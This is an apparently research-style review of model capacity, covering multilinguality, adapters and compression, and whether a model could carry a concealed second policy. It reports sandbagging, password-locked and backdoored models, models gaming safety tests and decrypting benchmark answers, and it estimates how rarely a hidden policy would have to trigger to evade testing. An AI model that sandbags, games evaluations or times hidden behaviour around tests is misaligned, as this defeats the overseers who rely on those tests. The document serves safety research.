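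The calculation also assumes the same amount of text for every language. It doesn't cover skills that appear rarely in training, or tasks that have less in common than two human languages do. In Fernandes and colleagues' experiments, rarely trained skills had more effective capacity than their share of the examples would suggest.

Longpre and colleagues also measured how pairs of languages affect each other. They compared a model trained equally on two languages with a model trained on one. A pair scores zero if the bilingual model needs exactly twice as much text in total to reach the same loss, and below zero if it needs more. They measured some scores directly and estimated the rest from how fine-tuning on one language affected others. Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Larger models had better scores, especially for the pairs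 that interfered most.

The benefit was often one-sided, except between languages with the same script and family. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another barely predicted how much it gained in return. The effect of script conflicts with the translation studies, where training with a similar language was hardly better than training with a dissimilar one when text was plentiful. It also differs from Chang and colleagues' results, in which similar grammar mattered much more than shared vocabulary.

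### Where the disagreement comes from

Recent studies seem to disagree about whether the curse exists. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, increased the number of languages besides English from 25 to 400 in models with three billion parameters. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 40 billion were English. The table shows the loss in English under two ways of dividing the other 60 billion tokens.

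| Other languages | Shares follow the available text | Rare languages get larger shares |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 |
| 50 | 2.678 | 2.681 |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 |
| 200 | 2.680 | 2.696 |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 |

When each language's share of the training data matched how much text was available, adding 375 languages had no lasting effect on English. But Foroutan and colleagues added the most common languages first, so the later ones added very little text, and the model may have learned little about them. When rare languages got larger shares, the model's loss on English text rose at every step, by 1.2% in total. Scores on English tests fell from 43.2% to 42.1%, a change within the margin of error.

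The result shows that a model can keep its ability in English as it learns more languages, but it does not show that learning 400 languages uses no capacity. Foroutan and colleagues attribute the curse of multilinguality to finite capacity combined with noisy text in rare languages, rather than to the number of languages itself.

They also showed that a shortage of text can look like a shortage of capacity. In models with 1.1 billion parameters and a fixed total of 100 billion tokens, raising the share of English above about 40% worsened performance in the other 29 languages. When the other languages kept their 90 billion tokens and English text was added on top, English could make up 60% of the total without harming them. That was about 135 billion tokens of English, more than any model with the fixed total had read, so the earlier harm came from the loss of text in the other languages rather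 than from competition with English for parameters.

Introducing languages in stages did not help. Each addition temporarily reduced performance on the earlier languages, a mild form of catastrophic forgetting. Performance recovered as training on them continued, and the average loss across the other languages ended about the same as when all of them were present from the start.

*UberWeb* (2026) goes further than Foroutan and colleagues, arguing that low-quality text often causes the apparent limits on capacity. Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on a single language were less efficient with a multilingual vocabulary than with one made for that language, especially in English. No other language was competing for these models' parameters, so the vocabulary alone explained the lower efficiency.

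Other experiments still find the curse in small models. Rahbar (2026), in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, trained a model with 1.49 million parameters to turn informal spellings such as "tmrw" into standard ones. The score was the share of necessary corrections the model made, after deducting any errors it introduced. Averaged over ten languages, the score was 0.312 when the model learned one language, 0.316 with two and 0.191 with twelve, a fall of about 40% from the peak. English fell from 0.384 to 0.088. Spanish and Italian, which Rahbar left out of the average, scored badly throughout because their datasets contained so few words that needed correcting. They were the only two languages to improve when the model also learned the other eleven.

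Rahbar acknowledges that this decline doesn't cleanly measure capacity. Training stopped after at most 8,000 steps of 256 words, enough for up to 58 passes through the English data alone but only seven through all twelve datasets together. The twelve-language model could have done worse partly because it was trained less on each language. Rahbar also ran a version with the total amount of data fixed, and the score fell by 52%. This rules out the growing dataset as the cause, but each language had less text, so this version can't isolate capacity either.

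Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, came closer to isolating the capacity cost. Their models read text as images, so the languages don't have to share a vocabulary. They trained models with 86 million parameters on 4, 8 and 16 languages, with the same amount of text per language and the same number of passes through it. They tested every model on the four languages common to all of them: English, Hindi, Ukrainian and Chinese. Going from 4 languages to 16 lowered performance on all five sets of tests. Adding four languages in the Latin alphabet lowered performance about as much as adding four in new scripts.

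Limited capacity is the most likely cause of that decline, since neither less text nor a crowded vocabulary can explain it. However, Kesen and colleagues had to use larger batches of examples for the models with more languages, which could also have had some effect. A model with 307 million parameters and 16 languages did better on all five sets of tests than the small model with four. It had 3.6 times the parameters for four times the languages, far more than the factor of 1.4 in Longpre and colleagues' formula. Kesen and colleagues tested no sizes in between, so we can't tell how few parameters would have been enough.

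The large model also did slightly better in English than a small English-only model, scoring 79.6 compared with 78.7 on one set of tests, even though the English-only model had trained on four times as much English. The small model with 16 languages scored 73.3. Part of the gap between the two small models comes from the 16-language model having trained on less English, so the gap overstates the capacity cost.

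These results are more consistent than their titles suggest. A small model with plenty of text in every language is likely to run short of capacity, as in Kesen and colleagues' experiment. A model with billions of parameters may have capacity to spare, particularly if most of the added languages have little text. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) likewise describes the curse as mainly affecting smaller models, while large ones may show little sign of it.

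Adding languages can also have benefits that tests on the original languages miss. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026) describes models that represent the meaning of sentences, trained on progressively larger sets of languages and tested on 1,560 languages. Training on more languages caused interference, but it also helped the models handle languages they had never trained on.

### Room for vectors and room for words

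Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, asked whether any such cost is unavoidable. They proved that the number of dimensions a model needs in its word vectors grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. About 30 extra dimensions are enough for the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

The theorem has three conditions. Concepts must have the same pattern of similarities in every language. For example, if "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "bark", then "Hund" must be closer to "Katze" than to "bellen". A word must also be closer to its translations than to any word for a different concept. Finally, no two words may be so close that the model can't tell them apart.

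Bafna and colleagues meet these conditions by joining a concept vector, which is the same in every language, end to end with a language vector, which is the same for every concept. For example, "Hund" is the dog vector followed by the German vector, and "chien" is the dog vector followed by the French one. The language vectors need only a small minimum angle between them, so the number that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as it does for features in superposition.

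The proof shows that suitable vectors exist, but not how many parameters a network needs to produce them. The network still has to learn, for example, that "Hund" means dog. Suppose it must match each of a language's 20,000 words to one of 20,000 concepts. Each match takes about 14.3 bits, so a language takes about 286,000 bits, which 143,000 parameters could hold at the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. For 7,000 unrelated languages, the dictionary would take about a billion parameters. Related languages have many similar words and would need fewer, but the number of parameters still grows roughly in proportion to the number of languages, not with its logarithm.

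The theorem is therefore compatible with the cost that Kesen and colleagues measured. In Bafna and colleagues' small experiments, transformers did show the curse, and its severity depended on the amount of computation, the choice of training examples and the languages tested.

The dictionary example also suggests a limit to Longpre and colleagues' formula. With φ/α at 0.24, the formula predicts that each further language needs fewer new parameters than the one before, with the number falling towards zero. Real languages have words and irregular forms found in no other language, so each should need at least some minimum number of new parameters. The formula fits models with up to 50 languages, but it would eventually underestimate the parameters needed to add more.

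## Language models trained to carry a second behaviour

Since 2024, several research groups have trained language models to behave one way by default and another way on a cue, such as a password in the prompt. They did so mainly to test methods of finding hidden behaviour, but their models are also the most direct evidence of how much of a model's capacity a second behaviour uses. If it used much, the model should do worse at ordinary tasks than it did before this training.

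### Ability before and after

In the best-known early experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave badly when given a cue, as a stand-in for deception that might arise in other ways. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues hid abilities instead in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). Their main models had seven billion parameters and imitated a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The tests covered programming, competition mathematics, criticism of faulty code and multiple-choice exam questions.

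A more complicated rule for switching made both behaviours less reliable. When each subject had its own password, the models did worse with the right password, and better without it, than when one password worked for every subject. The effect was greatest when the "subjects" were levels of difficulty in mathematics, which are hard to tell apart.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used a model ten times as large to study sandbagging, which means concealing one's true ability in a test. They trained a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, named Cedar, to perform like the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on all kinds of tasks unless it received a password. They report that the training let Cedar imitate the weaker model without degrading the original model's abilities. The tests included reasoning puzzles, programming, hacking challenges and graduate-level science questions.

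A model with eight billion parameters, stored separately, would take up about 11% of a model with 70 billion. Cedar probably didn't need to store one, because a large model may already contain enough information about common mistakes to make them deliberately.

The clearest losses in the same study came from two decoy models that had not been trained to conceal anything. Taylor and colleagues trained one to overuse double negatives and the other to switch languages occasionally while reasoning. Both lost about ten percentage points on the hacking challenges. The rules of the exercise did not allow a harmless model to score more than five points below the original on any test, so the team left these two out of the hacking test. The decoys scored close to the original models or above them on the remaining tests, but that comparison excludes the largest losses.

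That ten-point loss is also uncertain. The hacking test has 78 challenges, so ten points is about eight challenges, and a score near 50% has a standard error of almost six points. Even if the loss is real, a trivial habit of style can't have needed a tenth of the model's capacity. The extra training more likely disrupted the model's ability to produce the long sequences of commands that these challenges require.

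In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. On four tests of following instructions, three of these models kept an average of 95.4% of the original's performance. These three also sometimes invented facts they could not know, such as their number of parameters, and went off topic.

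Sheshadri and colleagues regard these problems as normal side effects of narrow fine-tuning. Such effects can be large. In an earlier batch of their models, about 11% of the examples in one training stage contained an error, and the worst-affected model went on to write the user's next message in 66% of its answers to a targeted test. Correcting the data reduced this to 0.6%. The remaining loss of 4.6% could likewise come from the training rather than from storing a second behaviour.

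*Backdoor4Good* (2026) tested cues with useful purposes, such as making a model behave more safely or state its identity. The paper reports only marginal changes on TruthfulQA (which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods), MT-Bench (which rates conversations) and three sentence-classification tests. The classification tests are easy for a modern language model, so they would probably show only serious damage.

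### Adapters and other small changes

A second way to estimate the cost is to ask how much of a model has to change before it behaves differently. Developers often fine-tune with a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small trainable addition to frozen weights. If a weight matrix W has d outputs and k inputs, the adapted matrix is

W′ = W + AB,

where A is a d-by-r matrix, B is an r-by-k matrix, and r is the rank. The adapter has r × (d + k) trainable numbers. At rank 1, A is a single column a and B is a single row b. For an input x, the adapter computes one number, b·x, and adds that multiple of a to the layer's output. The larger the part of the input that lies along b, the harder the adapter pushes the output along a.

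For a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a rank-1 adapter has 8,192 parameters, while the matrix itself has 16.8 million. Morris and colleagues report in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that adapting every layer of Llama 3 8B at rank 1 takes about three million parameters, or 0.04% of the model. The models in *AuditBench* used rank-64 adapters, so researchers may choose an adapter's size more for convenience than because the behaviour requires it.

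A single rank-1 adapter can be enough to make a model misbehave widely. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) studied this effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion parameters, by training one rank-1 adapter on risky financial advice, following a set-up that Turner, Soligo and colleagues introduced in 2025. The largest matrices in that model's layers measure 5,120 by 13,824, so such an adapter has at most about 19,000 parameters. The adapter had a large scaling factor, so these few parameters could still change the model's calculation a lot.

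The paper's subtitle is a question about whether emergent misalignment is a robust phenomenon. The result also concerns one behaviour replacing another, and a model that gives bad advice to everyone does not have to recognise when to give it.

Morris and colleagues went much further, down to 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes at 16 bits each. Their method, TinyLoRA, finds the directions in which each frozen weight matrix has the strongest effect and adjusts how the matrix uses the two strongest. The adjustment is a sum of fixed random matrices with trainable coefficients. Many layers share the same coefficients, so there can be as few as one trainable parameter.

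The rise from 76% to 91% on school mathematics required reinforcement learning. When the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was trained to imitate worked answers, it reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. With reinforcement learning, it reached 95% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model learning by imitation has to absorb every detail of the examples, relevant or not, while a reward reflects only what matters for success.

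They also trained the model on harder problems and tested it on six sets of questions:

| Trained parameters | School mathematics | Average of six mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 92.8% | 54.6% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 55.2% |

Training 13 parameters produced about two-thirds of the average gain from training all 7.6 billion. The exact fraction is uncertain because over 60% of the 13-parameter gain came from two contests with only 30 and 40 problems.

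The table also lists the untrained model at 88.2% on school mathematics, a figure Morris and colleagues took from earlier work, while the same model scored 76% in the main experiment. This 12-point gap for an unchanged model suggests that scores depend heavily on the details of the test, and that part of the headline gain may come from learning to answer in the expected form. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and Qwen may have seen similar problems during its original training.

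In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) proposed a measure that doesn't depend on the type of adapter. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length in bits of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a chosen score. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or an adapter, but its length excludes the model and standard software. Nobody can calculate the shortest length exactly, but any program that reaches the score gives an upper limit.

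A program of 4,358 bits raised Olmo3-32B's score on school mathematics to 72.2%. Without such a program, none of the three models tested scored above 29.6%. Another program, of 3,992 bits, raised Olmo3-7B's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4. The last few points can require a much longer program. SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters, reached its best mathematics score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model. After the developers' usual further training, though, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little improvement.

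### One bit per weight

These experiments set out to make a small change. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, instead took models that other developers had fine-tuned in the ordinary way and asked how far they could compress the result. They kept one bit per weight, the sign of its change, along with one scaling factor α for each matrix:

change ≈ α × (+1 or −1).

The factor starts as the average size of the differences. If four weights changed by 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.2, the factor starts at 0.2, and the rebuilt changes are 0.2, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.2. Liu and colleagues then adjusted the factors on 800 short passages of web text so that the rebuilt model's outputs matched those of the fine-tuned model.

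| Model | Test | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Rebuilt with BitDelta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | School mathematics | 13.6% | 22.7% | 20.2% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | TruthfulQA | 39.0% | 45.3% | 45.0% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | School mathematics | 52.7% | 47.6% | 48.8% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | TruthfulQA | 44.8% | 52.8% | 51.4% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | School mathematics | 37.8% | 32.8% | 31.5% |
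| Mistral 7B Instruct | TruthfulQA | 42.6% | 55.9% | 55.2% |

Most scores changed little after compression. The worst result in the table is for the smallest Llama model, which lost 2.5 points in mathematics, more than a quarter of its gain from fine-tuning. The stored change for that model took up 1.24 gigabytes, or about 1.5 bits per weight, compared with 13.48 gigabytes for the whole model. Liu and colleagues left the input and output layers uncompressed, which raised the average number of bits per weight.

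One bit per weight is still a large part of what a weight can hold, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that fine-tuning adds far less. The school mathematics dataset they used takes up about 30 million bits, while their smallest model has three billion weights. A change of one bit per weight would therefore be about 100 times larger than the data that produced it.

The rank of the change that training makes is also a poor guide to the smallest change that would do. Liu and colleagues tried to approximate the changes in Llama 2 7B Chat with matrices of rank 128, which take up as much memory as the one-bit version. The resulting model scored 17.8% in mathematics, but further adjustment lowered this to 11.8%, below the original model's 13.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning evidently spreads its changes over many directions. The new behaviour may not have needed them all, since training restricted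 to one direction can still change behaviour substantially.

Li and colleagues found in *D-QRELO* that one-bit storage fails after extensive fine-tuning, so a second behaviour that required a lot of learning would still need a larger change.

### Why so little is enough

Thirteen numbers are too few to encode a method for solving mathematics problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and that training changes only its style, for example by making it write out longer solutions. The numbers are also meaningless without the model, because the directions they adjust come from its weights.

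Experiments with untrained models support this explanation. Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied their full range of methods, up to training every weight, to a version of Olmo3-7B with random weights. Its best score on school mathematics was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained version. Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of their best performance, and that very small updates helped only the larger models, presumably because larger models have more abilities for a small change to draw on.

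Abilities also tend to survive fine-tuning that seems to remove them. In experiments on small, controlled tasks, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found that fine-tuning barely changed the abilities a model had already learned, and that a little further training could revive one that seemed lost. Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of the locked models' hidden performance by training on a single good answer, although exam questions took a few hundred. One correct demonstration restored the full performance of both sandbagging models that Taylor and colleagues tested. A single example couldn't teach a model to program, so the ability must still have been there.

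Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, compared behaviours that a model already had with behaviours that were new to it. They used Google's Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express apparent distress after several rounds of conversation. They trained adapters for the model on examples of this distress and, separately, on answering English questions in Greek and on mentioning birds in almost every sentence. Each time, they let only a random fraction of the adapter's parameters change. Training 5% of the parameters made the distress about as strong as training the whole adapter did, while the two new habits needed at least 25%.

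A second model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes pretends to have run code. Training with 5% of the adapter brought out 64% as much of this behaviour as full training did. The figure was zero for two behaviours that an earlier large search had not found in the model: lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs.

Gemma can presumably write Greek and knows about birds, so it had the abilities for all three behaviours but was readier to use some than others. Kane and colleagues stopped each run after 100 steps, so the percentages partly reflect how fast a model learns and don't give the smallest adapter that could hold each behaviour. In a separate comparison with other models, Gemma needed 15% to 25% of the adapter to recover its distress. The order is still informative. Strengthening an existing tendency takes the smallest change, redirecting an existing ability takes a larger one, and adding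 an ability the model lacks should take a larger one still.

A concealed second policy might need little extra capacity for the same reason. A model that can write secure code has usually also learned what insecure code looks like. It can use its existing programming skills to write either kind, so it only needs an added rule for when to write insecure code.

### Costs that the tests could miss

The behaviours in these studies are much simpler than scheming. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their models may contain a fixed rule, such as "do badly unless the password is present", while real reasons for hiding an ability could depend on the situation in complicated ways. A schemer would have to judge whether its developers were watching and what it could gain by acting. Models performed worse with several passwords, which suggests that more complex conditions reduce performance, but none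 of these studies measured how fast the loss grows with complexity.

The researchers also wanted their models to stay capable. Cedar had to seem like an ordinary model to the team that examined it, and its makers chose a training method partly to protect its abilities. Their success shows that a model can gain a second behaviour with little loss of capability when its developers work to prevent that loss. Training that produced a second behaviour by accident might reduce capability more.

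Most of the tests are too coarse to detect a small drop in performance. Suppose two models each answer about half of a set of questions correctly. To detect a difference of half a percentage point at two standard errors, a researcher would need about 80,000 questions, or somewhat fewer if they compared the models question by question. The hacking test has 78 questions. Loss on ordinary text is far more sensitive, because every word provides a measurement. When Foroutan and colleagues added languages to a model, its English loss rose by 1.2%, but its English test scores fell by an amount within the margin of error.

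Fine-tuning alone can change scores by more than a hidden behaviour would. Ordinary training for conversation lowered the mathematics scores of Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B by about five points each and raised their TruthfulQA scores by eight and thirteen points respectively. Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original mixes these effects with any loss in performance caused by the second behaviour.

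A fairer comparison needs two models with similar extra training, only one of which has a concealed behaviour. Kane and colleagues trained five such pairs from Qwen3-8B. In one pair, the first model left out warnings of danger only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review the answer, and the second always gave them. They used the pairs to test detection, but researchers could use the same design to isolate how much a concealed behaviour worsens a model's text prediction, by measuring each model's loss on a large body of ordinary text.

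Nearly all of these models also learned their second behaviour after pretraining had given them their abilities. The one exception comes from Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained models of 18 million parameters to apply sequences of simple functions to lists of digits. Some learned the task first and the password afterwards, while others learned both together from the start. Unlocking the second group took two to four times as many examples. A behaviour that develops along with a model's abilities may therefore be more deeply embedded in the weights than one added later, and its cost could differ.

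## How a network selects which stored model to run

A password-locked model shows its hidden ability when a user types the password, and most packing experiments also rely on a person to indicate which stored model to run. The researcher supplies the sign key for parameter superposition, the task number for PackNet and the permutation key for TrojanNet. Many other methods also give each task its own components, and according to Wortsman and colleagues, all of them except SupSup need to be given the task's identity both in training and in use.

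A network with a concealed second policy would have to work out from its input which policy to run, using its own weights and without outside help. Specifying the choice takes little information, about 11.3 bits for one of 2,500 models and one bit for one of two. The hard part is choosing correctly from the input.

### Guessing the task from the network's confidence

SupSup can choose a mask without a task label because a network usually gives more confident answers with the right mask than with the wrong one. Wortsman and colleagues measure confidence by entropy,

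H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ),

where pᵢ is the probability the network gives to answer i. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when every answer has the same share.

The most direct approach is to run the network once with each mask and pick the mask with the lowest entropy, but with 2,500 masks that takes 2,500 runs. The one-gradient version blends all K masks into one:

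blended mask = α₁M₁ + α₂M₂ + … + α_K M_K.

Every α starts at 1/K, so a connection that half the masks use has half its full weight. The system runs the network once with this blend of masks, then calculates how fast the entropy would fall if each α alone rose slightly. It picks the mask whose α gives the fastest fall.

Suppose a network outputs a single score, which means "yes" if positive and "no" if negative, with more confidence the further it is from zero. The weights are 2, −1 and 1, and every input is 1. Mask A keeps the first and third weights, and mask B keeps the second and third. An equal blend of the masks gives a score of 1 − 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Raising A's share increases the score at a rate of 3, while raising B's share doesn't change it, so the system picks A. Running the masks separately gives scores of 3 and 0, so the choice is the same. In a deeper network, the gradient only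 approximates the comparison between separate runs.

Guessing which mask to use takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network, and running the chosen mask takes another forward pass. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the total is about four forward passes instead of one. That total excludes comparing the gradient with every mask. In the 2,500-task experiment, each mask had about 315,000 entries, so one guess involved about 790 million entries, roughly as many as 2,500 separate runs would. A graphics processor can do these simple sums in parallel, but the work still grows with the number of stored models.

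The system still guessed reliably which task it faced when there were 2,500 tasks. It guessed from a single image, and a wrong guess counted as zero accuracy for the whole batch. Overall accuracy was 93.45%, so the guess must have been right at least that often, compared with one time in 2,500 by chance.

The method worked much better when the network had extra outputs that no task used. Training pushes these outputs down on the kind of image a mask was trained for, but not on other kinds, so they stay higher when the mask is wrong. The table shows accuracy on 250 tasks for a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. Separate networks averaged 96.6%.

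| Outputs in the last layer | Mask chosen by entropy | Mask chosen by the unused outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 57.0% | 88.2% |
| 100 | 92.8% | 94.9% |
| 200 | 95.7% | 95.9% |

Going from 25 outputs to 200 makes each mask nearly 10% longer, which is part of the price of doing without a label.

Telling similar tasks apart takes more evidence. To distinguish 36 rotations of the digits, each 10 degrees from the next, Wortsman and colleagues used all 128 images in a batch and ruled out half the masks at a time. Accuracy was 96.1%, against an upper bound of 98.0%. They also applied the one-gradient guess to BatchE, the method that stores scaling factors instead of masks. With 250 tasks, BatchE's accuracy was 55.7% when they guessed the task from one image and 92.0% when they used 128.

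SupSup can also train without task labels. Every 100 batches, it either picked an existing mask or, if none was a clear match, started a new one. Its accuracy was 93.45% after 2,000 tasks, then fell to 92.54% after 2,500 because it had reached its limit on masks.

Wortsman and colleagues report that guessing the mask fails when a network is too confident with the wrong one, and that this limits the method on harder and more varied problems. A concealed policy would face a more basic difficulty. Only one mask works for a given shuffle of the pixels, but a model could carry out either of two policies confidently on the same request, so its confidence would not show which one to run.

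### Parameter superposition with an uncertain key

Cheung and colleagues left the automatic choice of a key to future work and suggested that gradient descent might learn the key. Their experiment that came closest to automatic choice cycled through 1,000 keys as the images rotated. It required only a signal for when the cycle restarted, not the angle of each image.

The drop in accuracy doesn't isolate the effect of uncertainty, since the network also had to store 100 times as many models.

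If a fraction f of the signs in a binary key are wrong, the retrieval formula subtracts the contributions of those inputs instead of adding them. The retrieved output is then, on average, 1 − 2f times the correct one. In the earlier example with four inputs, the correct output was 7, the sum of 1, 2, 1 and 3. Getting one sign wrong gives 5, 3, 5 or 1, depending on which sign it is, for an average of 3.5.

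If 10% of a key's signs are wrong, the output keeps 80% of its strength, and noise from the other stored models becomes 1.25 times as large relative to it. A wide network could probably tolerate that. With another task's key, about half the signs are wrong, so none of the intended model's output remains, and the network instead retrieves the other task's model at full strength. A network that computed its own keys could therefore make small errors in a key, but if it confused one key with another, it would run the wrong model.

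### On/off indicators

In circuits in superposition, the switch is part of the calculation. Each small network carries an on/off indicator α, which should be 1 if the network is active and 0 if it is not. In the hand-coded rotation test, two of each small network's four neurons updated the indicator at every layer:

new α = ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5).

The network removes small errors in the indicator α by turning any value below 0.25 into 0 and any value above 0.75 into 1. A single neuron computing ReLU(2α − 1) would double the error at each layer, so an indicator that started at 0.95 would fall to 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and then 0.2.

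The indicator controls the other two neurons, which carry the rotating vector. If r is one coordinate of the rotated vector, between −1 and 1, the small network computes

ReLU(r + 2α − 1) − α.

When α is 1, this equals r. When α is 0, it equals zero, because r − 1 is never positive.

The calculation also first broke down in the indicators. The developers think that seizures began when noise pushed the indicators of inactive networks above 0.25, and then spread. They could have stored the indicators once, at the start, and copied them from layer to layer. They didn't because they wanted a general method and expect that in a real network, which circuits run later depends on the results of earlier ones. But the developers set the indicators in the input, so the test didn't require the host to decide which small networks to run.

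Language models learn to compute signals of this kind during training. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found directions in a model's activations that indicate whether it recognises a person, film or other named thing. By strengthening or weakening these directions, the researchers could make a model refuse to answer questions about things it knew, or invent facts about things it didn't know. One researcher who has discussed the rotation test with its developers says that a single neuron in the first layer of GPT-2 Small provides this kind of signal.

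Recognising a name takes far less computation than looking up a fact, so a switch can be much smaller than what it controls. The researcher also notes that after one attention layer, GPT-2 Small has a rough summary of a text's subject and style, which later layers could use to turn whole groups of circuits on or off. Training on text constantly rewards these signals because they help with ordinary prediction, but it would not directly reward a switch for a policy that never runs in training.

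### How easily a model learns a cue

A network can easily learn a rare cue, even when most of its training text is unrelated. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that roughly the same number of documents was enough to teach a cue to models of different sizes, even though the larger models had trained on much more text and the documents made up a smaller share of it.

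Those cues were fixed pieces of text, which a model can recognise with very little computation. A schemer's cue would be harder to recognise, because no single phrase distinguishes a test from real use. The difficulty-based passwords that made Greenblatt and colleagues' models less reliable were also harder to recognise.

### Suspecting a test

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, concludes that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading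 it.

Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months. The models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Constantin (2026) in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

Some models not only suspect that they are being tested but also identify the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, and decrypted the benchmark's answers.

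A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters for a concealed policy only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic looked for such an effect by examining Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated safety audits. In 43% of the transcripts, awareness of being tested appeared to influence a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little indication of how large the influence was or whether it made behaviour better or worse.

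In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. Adding a sentence that said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. With the earlier Fable 5.1, the same sentence cut cheating only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. Because the model was told about the test, the result also doesn't show that it could have recognised the test unaided.

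In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas a scheming model would aim to do better in them. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured improved its performance if the description was correct and lowered it if the description was wrong.

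These results may be compatible, because peralice's added sentence also hinted at what the test measured. The models may have been responding less to being tested than to what they thought the tester wanted. A difference in behavior between tests and real use does not prove that a model has a second policy, since a single policy of doing what seems to be wanted would also produce that difference.

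### Telling tests from real use

The 96% figure comes only from tests, so it doesn't measure how well a model distinguishes tests from real use. A model that classified every conversation as a possible test would score 100% without distinguishing the two. Measuring this also requires the rate at which the model classifies real use as a possible test.

Even a 96% rate of detecting tests would be too low to hide a policy that ran whenever the model did not detect one. The policy would run in 4% of test episodes, so its chance of never appearing in 100 independent test episodes would be 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 1.7%. To have a 99% chance of staying hidden through 10,000 such episodes, it could run in only about one test episode in a million.

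A more cautious policy would stay hidden unless the model had positive evidence of real use. It could miss most opportunities and still run often. If it ran in 1% of real conversations and in only one test in a million, it would run 10,000 times in a million real conversations. But the evidence that triggered it would have to be 10,000 times as common in real use as in tests.

Brazilek and Ornament (2026) call this ability "deployment awareness" in *Plan B for Alignment*. They say nobody has measured it rigorously, partly because trying to measure it blurs the line between test and real use. They propose making real use look more like a safety test, which would give a model less evidence that it was safe to switch.

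## From packing capacity to the cost of a concealed second policy

A model that could tell real use from testing would still need room in its weights for the policy it switched to. The packing experiments suggest a ceiling on what that room would cost, through a short argument:

1. A host network's weights have room for more than one model.
2. A concealed second policy needs no more room than an unrelated model with the same abilities.
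3. Storing the second policy therefore lowers the host's performance by no more than packing the unrelated model would.

The experiments support premise 1 for hosts much larger than their tasks require. ResNet-50 could hold ten image classifiers because each needed only a small part of it. The premise fails for two unrelated models that each need the whole host, since the weights can't contain enough information for both.

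Premise 2 is true of the best possible arrangement of the weights. Two policies in one model would have much in common, but an engineer could ignore that overlap and store them as two unrelated models. Ordinary training might not find an arrangement that good. In that respect, Fernandes and colleagues' translation models did about as well on German and Chinese as a separate model for each language with half the parameters.

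The conclusion covers only storage, and the height of the ceiling depends on how large the unrelated model is.

### Three estimates of the storage cost

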